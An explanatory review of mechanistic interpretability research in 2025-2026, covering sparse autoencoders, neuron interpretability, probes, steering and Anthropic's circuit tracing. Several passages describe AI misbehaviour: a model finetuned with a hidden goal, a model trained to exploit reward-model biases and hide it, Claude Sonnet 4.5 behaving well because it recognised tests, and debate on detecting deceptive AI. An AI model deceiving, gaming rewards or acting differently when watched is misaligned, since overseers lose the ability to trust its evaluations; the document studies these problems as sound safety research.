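# Mechanistic interpretability in 2025: circuit tracing, parameter decomposition and the turn against sparse autoencoders

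## What researchers were trying to explain, and who paid for it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. Developers choose a large language model's architecture and training data, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, and nobody knows in advance what any of those numbers will do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, sets a fairly high standard for understanding a network. Researchers must be able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

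Mechanistic interpretability changed direction in 2025. Its most used tool, the sparse autoencoder, performed worse than simpler methods in several tests. Anthropic published a way to trace a model's steps on a single prompt, and a group at Apollo Research, later at Goodfire, began to take apart a model's weights. All of this work starts from the difficulty that the parts engineers build into a network are not obviously the parts that carry meaning.

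### From tokens to a prediction

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. In "The capital of France is", for example, attention can carry information about "France" to the position of "is", where the model has to predict the next word. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer then processes each position separately. Attention and MLP layers alternate, dozens of times in a large model. At the end, the model compares the vector at the last position with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

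A network's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one activation from the residual stream, then adds that activation times one fixed vector back to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). This simplicity made neurons the natural first place to look for meaning, and in image models the search went well for a while. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls a "car detector" neuron that drew on wheel detectors firing below the car. The results in language models were disappointing. A few neurons made sense immediately, but most were polysemantic, meaning that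 they responded to a mix of different words and concepts.

### Superposition

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. For example, a two-dimensional space can represent three concepts, say cats, tax law and the colour red. Their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, but they can point 120 degrees apart, with cats at (1, 0), tax law at (−0.5, 0.87) and red at (−0.5, −0.87).

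Researchers can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the current vector by the concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. When the text is only about cats, the vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero, a common operation in neural networks, leaves only the reading for cats. When cats and tax law occur together, the vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identifies the right two concepts but at half strength. When all three concepts occur at once, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

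The scheme therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning few occur at the same time. The scheme also makes neurons hard to interpret. If each coordinate in the example is one neuron, the first changes with all three concepts, and the second goes up for tax law and down for red. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, with room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles and so interfere only a little.

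If concepts are directions, researchers can use them in simple ways. They can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. In effect, the probe learns one direction and a threshold. Steering changes a model's output by adding to its activations or altering them. In "Golden Gate Claude", its best-known demonstration of steering, Anthropic amplified a model's direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Sharkey and colleagues count the success of both methods as evidence that at least some concepts are directions, but their review also cites work on models in which some concepts are not.

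### The sparse autoencoder

A probe can only find a concept that someone thought of and labelled. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) was an attempt to find the directions without labels. It is a small network with a very wide middle layer, which researchers train on activations from one place in the model, collected over a large amount of text. For an activation vector x, the standard form is:

- Encoder: f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
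- Decoder: x̂ = W_d f + b_d
- Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector f has one entry for each feature and usually has many more entries than x. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and ideally matches a concept a person can name. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers normally also hold the columns of W_d to a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making f small and W_d large. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f.

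The three concepts in the plane show why the penalty is needed. Their directions add up to zero, so the vector for cats equals 1 × cats and also 2 × cats + 1 × tax law + 1 × red. Both versions rebuild it perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is the one a person would call correct. But the penalty also lowers the best value for cats from 1 to 1 − λ/2, because a slightly wrong reconstruction with a smaller penalty gives a lower total loss than an exact one.

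In 2024 researchers hoped that this procedure, at sufficient scale, would yield a complete list of a model's concepts. An auditor could then, in principle, look up whether a model had a concept of deceiving its user and check when it was active. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to describe them. Some features were subtle, such as "genres of music that express discontent". But Amodei wrote that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million would be about 3 per cent of the total.

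### What the field's own review complained about

*Open Problems* appeared in January 2025. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled it for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The paper's authors included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. It criticises SAEs, which several of its authors had built themselves.

The review describes reverse engineering in three steps. Researchers decompose the network into parts, hypothesize what activates each part and what its activity changes further on, and test the hypothesis. If the test fails, they have to change either the hypothesis or the decomposition. Starting from the network instead of from human concepts matters because a model may use a method that a person wouldn't guess. For example, a small transformer learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, with a Fourier transform, which researchers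 understood only in retrospect.

SAEs belong to the first step, where Sharkey and colleagues found many problems with them. The most obvious is reconstruction error. Researchers can measure it by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's version of them and seeing how much worse the model performs. When researchers did this to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but at the limit it has one feature for each data point, which explains nothing. Much of the error is predictable from the original activations, so the SAE seems to miss some kinds of structure systematically.

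Critics also argue that sparsity is a poor stand-in for interpretability. As a dictionary grows, one feature may split into several narrower ones. The review notes that people disagree about whether this is a fault, since the narrower features can still be accurate. Absorption seems worse. A feature for words that begin with S may not activate on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" already covers that case and the sparsity penalty is lower with one active feature than with two. Anyone who relied on the general feature would miss those cases without knowing it. The features also depend on the text used to train the SAE, which fits poorly with the aim of finding a network's fundamental units. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one.

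The criticism of SAEs that most influenced later work was that they describe activations, which are only the inputs and outputs of a mechanism. Listing the features at one layer and the next does not explain how the weights between them turn the first set into the second. Better training might reduce the reconstruction error, but it would not provide that explanation. Anthropic's attribution graphs and Apollo's work on weights are two different attempts to provide it.

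### Doubts about superposition itself

The review left open whether superposition is a fact about networks or just a useful assumption. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped produce the original evidence for superposition, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from Goodfire. The essay re-examines an image-model circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. No later neuron reads that combination back out, and Cammarata now considers the original interpretation a mistake. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, counted separately) had one main function. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, using weaker tools on an older model, estimated that about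 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the essay's technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, tested one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given only a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Tigges and colleagues grant that some neurons are polysemantic. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, measured 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models did need a smaller share of their neurons on each token (37.9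 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model, 21.5 per cent in the largest). But the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold, and an explanation is short only if that number is small.

Part of the disagreement is over whether to judge a neuron by its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output only adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

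These results weaken the main argument for building SAEs, which was that individual neurons are hopeless to interpret. But the vectors that neurons write to the residual stream must still overlap, even if every neuron has a single meaning, because a typical MLP layer has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### The organisations and the money

Interpretability had been central to Anthropic's research since its founding, and Amodei's essay set a deadline for it. Anthropic's stated goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei compared the eventual tool to an MRI scan that would find tendencies to deceive or seek power, and that developers could repeat after each attempt to fix the model. The timetable is less settled than the 2027 goal suggests, because he also bet that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI" within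 five to ten years, which means 2030 at the earliest. He saw the work as urgent because he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability, and told competitors that Anthropic would try to use it to gain a commercial advantage.

One critical response, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, argues that interpretability is not a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful systems. The researcher who wrote the post had once believed that it was. A correction to the post acknowledges that Amodei had not called interpretability the only reliable path.

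Google DeepMind also funds its own team. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a large public set of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Few outside researchers could have afforded to train these themselves. The team then ran some of the tests in which SAEs did worse than other methods.

Goodfire is a start-up that sells interpretability. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Tom McGrath, previously led a research team at Google DeepMind. Goodfire announced a $50 million Series A round on 17 April 2025, about six months after raising $7 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025). Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic among the others. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports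 a $150 million Series B round on 5 February 2026, led by B Capital, that valued the company at $1.25 billion. The three rounds total $207 million.

Goodfire wants to sell tools for designing models as well as inspecting them. Its Series B announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, says Goodfire halved a language model's hallucinations with training guided by interpretability and found a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers by studying a biological model. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches.

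That same month OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, and one of OpenAI's competitors was a Goodfire shareholder. OpenAI's rules for the programme include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

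Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, kept working on neurons when much of the field had moved to SAEs. In 2024 its researchers published a system that automatically writes descriptions of neurons, and Shone and Dunlap used those descriptions as a point of comparison two years later. Its part in the OpenAI programme concerns behaviour more than mechanisms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work in which Transluce staff review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored).

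## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

The easiest way to test an SAE is to choose a concept with labelled examples and compare the SAE with methods that learn from the labels. Several groups did this around the start of 2025, and the SAEs usually did worse. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds, because researchers built them to find concepts that nobody had labelled. There is much less evidence about that task, but simple methods have done well at it too.

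### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on each of two tasks: detecting a concept in a text, and steering a model to write about it. It used Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which had public SAEs, and took 500 concepts from the written descriptions of those SAEs' features. For each concept, the methods that need labels could learn from 144 examples, half of which contained the concept. Some test examples were deliberately difficult, using a word associated with the concept in a different sense.

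Difference of means was the simplest serious competitor to SAEs. It averages a model's activations over texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't, which gives a direction w. Researchers detect the concept in a new activation h by computing h · w, and steer the model by replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. Steering with an SAE feature works the same way, with the feature's direction as w.

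Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A perfect answer that ignores the concept therefore gets nothing, and neither does gibberish about the Golden Gate Bridge. The averages over two layers of each model were:

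| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning (training a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose the feature, so the SAE often had a suitable feature but the written description pointed to the wrong one. They acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to be about individual words and miss more abstract concepts. However, needing labels removes the SAE's main advantage. A classifier that only counted words did about as well, which suggests that much of the detection task didn't require looking inside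 the model.

Labels did not improve the SAE's steering score. The linear probe was nearly the best at detection but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that indicates a concept evidently does not always make the model write about it. Prompting also beat every method that changes activations, which makes AxBench a poor result for activation steering in general. The best of those methods averaged 0.543. Wu and colleagues introduced it themselves, and it learns one direction for both tasks from labelled texts.

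Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought that poor descriptions explained the steering result as well. Instead of using the automatic descriptions, they matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". A feature matched a tag if the share of a post's tokens that activated it predicted whether the post had that tag. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. On several of the forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. When they looked only at whether the concept appeared, most of the gap to prompting disappeared, so the features generally caused what their new labels described.

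This is a real correction, but the comparison with LoRA favors SAEs. The LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, while the SAE score comes from simpler concepts that Jørgensen and Hansen selected because a feature matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on the original ones, and LoRA might have too if they had rerun it. Their result makes it likely that SAEs contain some good steering directions, but someone who picks a feature from a public list by its description should still expect something closer to the original result. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful in research than in products.

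### Detecting harmful intent

Researchers hoped that probes using SAE features would beat ordinary linear probes when the data differed from the training set, though nobody expected them to win on similar data. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including those that reflect accidental patterns in the training set. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should have to rely on the few concepts that matter most, and those should carry over to new data.

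In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this idea on prompts with harmful intent. Their 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless requests from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text designed to get a model to comply) to some of the harmful requests. They also made some alarming prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A second test set of 3,850 prompts came from different datasets, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making alarming prompts innocent, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

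A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.999 on this shifted test set. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat transcripts closed about half of the gap.

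The team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUROC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on the shifted set. So the information that the SAE discarded hardly mattered until the data changed, which is when a safety monitor would need it most.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a parallel study on many more datasets and found that sparse SAE probes rarely beat simpler methods, doing so mainly when the labels were badly corrupted and possibly when there was little data. They also showed that a simpler method could spot flaws in a dataset, the one job for which DeepMind had found SAEs clearly helpful.

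In DeepMind's example of such a flaw, only the harmless prompts in an early version of the data contained questions, so a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The team fixed this before the final comparison. The fix helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks, so the published gap slightly understates the value of having an SAE.

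Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing, he argued, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that they are now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should do better. One member of the team replied that harmful intent is still something SAEs ought to help with, and that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggested that the SAE lacked the right concept.

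The objection seems right about the probes that used only a few features. It doesn't apply to the reconstruction result, because that probe could use everything the SAE had kept.

Marks also argued that when an obvious method from outside interpretability beats SAEs, people should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, not just of SAEs. By this standard, a linear probe is an outside method if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. The DeepMind result therefore reflects worse on the field than DeepMind concluded.

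Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable where nobody can collect data that isolates what they care about. Suppose a classifier predicts profession from biographies but relies partly on gender, and gender and profession go together in all the available data. No set of labels can separate the two, but a person could recognise the features that concern gender and remove them. Marks and colleagues had demonstrated this with SAEs. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepted that this weakened the evidence but not the argument. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up much in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

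### DeepMind's change of priorities

The DeepMind team stopped research into understanding and improving SAEs, though only "for the moment". It kept using SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating strange behaviour in models, and said that others should still work on their known faults. Its own probing result would not have been enough to prompt this decision. Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for steering and for removing knowledge from a model, and the few clear successes were mostly in niche settings. The team speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. It planned to move on to comparing models with one another (model diffing), studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting reasoning models.

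By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now preferred problems with a measurable result, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains. The essay criticizes the team's 2024 work on SAEs, much of which went into lowering the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, although nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team now considers SAEs powerful for discovering things no one expected, but recommends building a dataset instead once researchers know what they are looking for.

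The same month, on 19 December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a much larger collection of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders (relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP layer's output from its input) for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The release also includes crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several layers at once. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* still repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority for Google DeepMind. McDougall and colleagues made the tools because many other researchers were using SAEs.

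### Whether the features belong to the model

An SAE can be useful even if its features are not the units the model uses. If they are, two SAEs trained on the same model should learn roughly the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs.

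Later work makes that figure less alarming. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features which reappear from run to run account for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, though, they tend to cover the same small region of activation space in each run, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. This means the region is a property of the model, even though the individual features found there depend partly on chance.

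The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so it is a poor indicator of whether the features have settled.

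In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. On the usual evaluations, these restricted SAEs did almost as well as normal ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and at identifying a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). They did as well at editing one fact about a thing, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

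Directions that are "close to random" can still reflect a good deal of learning. In the variant that came closest to normal SAEs, each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its starting point. Directions that could not move at all usually did worse. They explained 58 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for a normal SAE of the same type, and their editing scores were around 0.6, so training clearly achieves something. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the evaluations, which barely distinguish learned features from nearly random ones, rather than as a verdict on SAEs.

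They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones.

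That is a problem for safety, since an auditor is likely to care about rare features. Even when an SAE finds a rare feature, the feature may not activate reliably. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked which features stayed active in SAEs for GPT-2, a small older model. These SAEs keep only the k most active features on each token. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction, but the chance that a rare feature stayed active after paraphrasing fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Many rare features are barely active enough to rank in the top k, so a small change in wording can drop them from it. Some of them may respond to the wording itself, in which case a paraphrase should switch them off.

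### Finding what nobody has labelled

The best-known test of discovery is an auditing game that Anthropic published in March 2025. Researchers finetuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks SAEs have proved useful for.

Marks, who worked on the game, later said that semantic search of the training data, which matches meaning instead of exact words, had turned out to be a good baseline. Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than people had realised. But semantic search requires the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. It would also help less if a model acquired a goal that no document in the data described.

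DeepMind's other examples of discovery include features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. Its researchers still disagree about how much work on SAEs such findings justify. In the exchange with Marks, one argued that SAEs resemble other unsupervised methods, such as clustering, and may not generate better hypotheses than techniques that need neither access to a model's internals nor expensive training. Marks attributed only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems.

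Once researchers have identified a problem, they can often go back to simpler methods. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent, but the model was behaving well because it had become better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for awareness of being evaluated from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. According to DeepMind's account, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. Changing the activations can have side effects, so some of the 8 per cent may not reflect what the model would do if it believed the situation was real, but the 0 per cent was clearly unreliable.

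### The dispute over detecting deception

Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 depends on interpretability working where ordinary tests fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, rejected the usual argument for expecting this in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (May 2025). The argument is that a deceptive AI can give testers the answers they want, but that faking its internal processing would be much harder.

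Nanda complains that people hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Superposition and the errors in current tools already prevent confident conclusions, even about a model that isn't trying to hide anything. Ruling out deception is harder still, because researchers who find no sign of it may have missed it. It is unclear whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough. Nanda doesn't expect any method to be highly reliable against a superintelligent system and recommends combining imperfect safeguards, including interpretability.

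One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part, leaving out any deception hidden in the rest. This proposal assumes that harmless parts stay harmless when combined. Another reader pointed out that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they try to explain.

DeepMind's linear probe for harmful intent scored 0.999, and Nanda told the podcast 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that actually works. But in the discussion under the essay, he wrote that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar data from new generations of models. DeepMind had thousands of labelled prompts and one fixed model for its harmful-intent probe, whereas nobody has a comparable set of examples of a future model actually scheming.

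The strongest reply to Nanda accepts most of this. If a safe model and a dangerous one behave identically in every test that developers run, no analysis of those results can tell them apart. The two models must differ on some input, or the dangerous one would do no harm, but the testers may never try that input. Looking inside the model at least gives them a chance of finding the difference. Another reader added that companies train their models hard to sound friendly, so what a commercial model says about itself may be weaker evidence than the same words from a laboratory model. Nanda agreed in principle. If these replies are right, better behavioural tests cannot fully replace interpretability, though neither reply shows that interpretability is reliable.

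## Tracing a model's steps on a single prompt

An SAE feature can show that a concept is present at some point in a model, but not what produced it or what it affects. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing these causes and effects for one prompt and one predicted token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features, input tokens and error terms contributed to the prediction.

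### Building the graph

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Because a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, its features can stand in for the layer's computation. In a CLT, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ is the MLP output there, the CLT computes:

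- Encoder: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)
- Reconstruction: ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and y_ℓ, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to several layers, which makes the graphs shorter. Models often strengthen the same concept over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary per-layer transcoders had a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced that path to features in layer 1.

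Substituting the CLT for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model, but small errors add up across layers, so its output often differs from the original's. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add the exact difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's version as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones, and the divisors that the normalisation layers use to rescale the residual stream. Because of the error terms, the local replacement model always gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

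With everything else frozen, the contributions to a feature simply add up until they reach its threshold. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} measures how strongly the source's output, carried along the residual stream and through the frozen attention, matches the direction that the target reads.

Here is one edge with invented numbers. A "Texas" feature has activation 3 and writes in the direction (0.2, 0.1) at one layer and (0.1, 0) at the next. A later "say Austin" feature at the same position reads the direction (2, 1). Ignoring attention and normalisation, the two writes add up to (0.3, 0.1), so the weight is (0.3, 0.1) · (2, 1) = 0.7 and the edge is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. If a "capital" feature adds 1.2 and an error term subtracts 0.4, the total input is 2.9, which is above a threshold of 1, so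 "say Austin" is active. Without the "Texas" feature, the input would be 0.8 and "say Austin" would be off.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output along all direct and indirect paths. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the total influence, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

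Hundreds of nodes may still be left, so researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters when the model is completing an acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. They did not measure how sensible their groups were and left readers to judge.

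The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or activate groups of features in that model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Capitals, sums and rhymes

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The other was a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, consistent with a memorised association. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

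The swap is better evidence than some of the other tests because the intervention did not guarantee that the model would answer with the capital of California. The direct effect of one feature on the next, by contrast, follows almost automatically from how the researchers intervene. One weakness is that the interventions often have to be unnaturally strong, such as setting a feature to a negative multiple of its original value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

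For 36 + 59, the graph had parallel paths. On one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for that combination, which promoted sums ending in 5. On another, features for adding roughly 36 to roughly 60 activated one for a sum near 92. Together the two paths give 95. Suppressing the "ends in 6" feature made the model answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the explanation is incomplete.

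When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues note that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and that this is separate from how it learns to do arithmetic.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This role would be hard to guess from the reference list alone, and the researchers had mislabelled some of the addition features when they relied only on text examples.

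In a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku write a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, activating the features for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the CLT lacks some of the features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has since used transcoder circuits to study how planning develops in larger models.

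Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers, and to keep this secret. One feature for those biases was active in all 100 short chat prompts, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. Five other features that seemed related were active in 19 to 100 per cent of the chat prompts and in at most 3 per cent of the texts without the format. One of the biases was a preference for adding an extra poem about the task after a requested poem. Suppressing the features cut the probability of the model doing this from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. Auditors want results like this, but Lindsey and colleagues warn of a very significant chance that the method will miss the computation that matters for safety.

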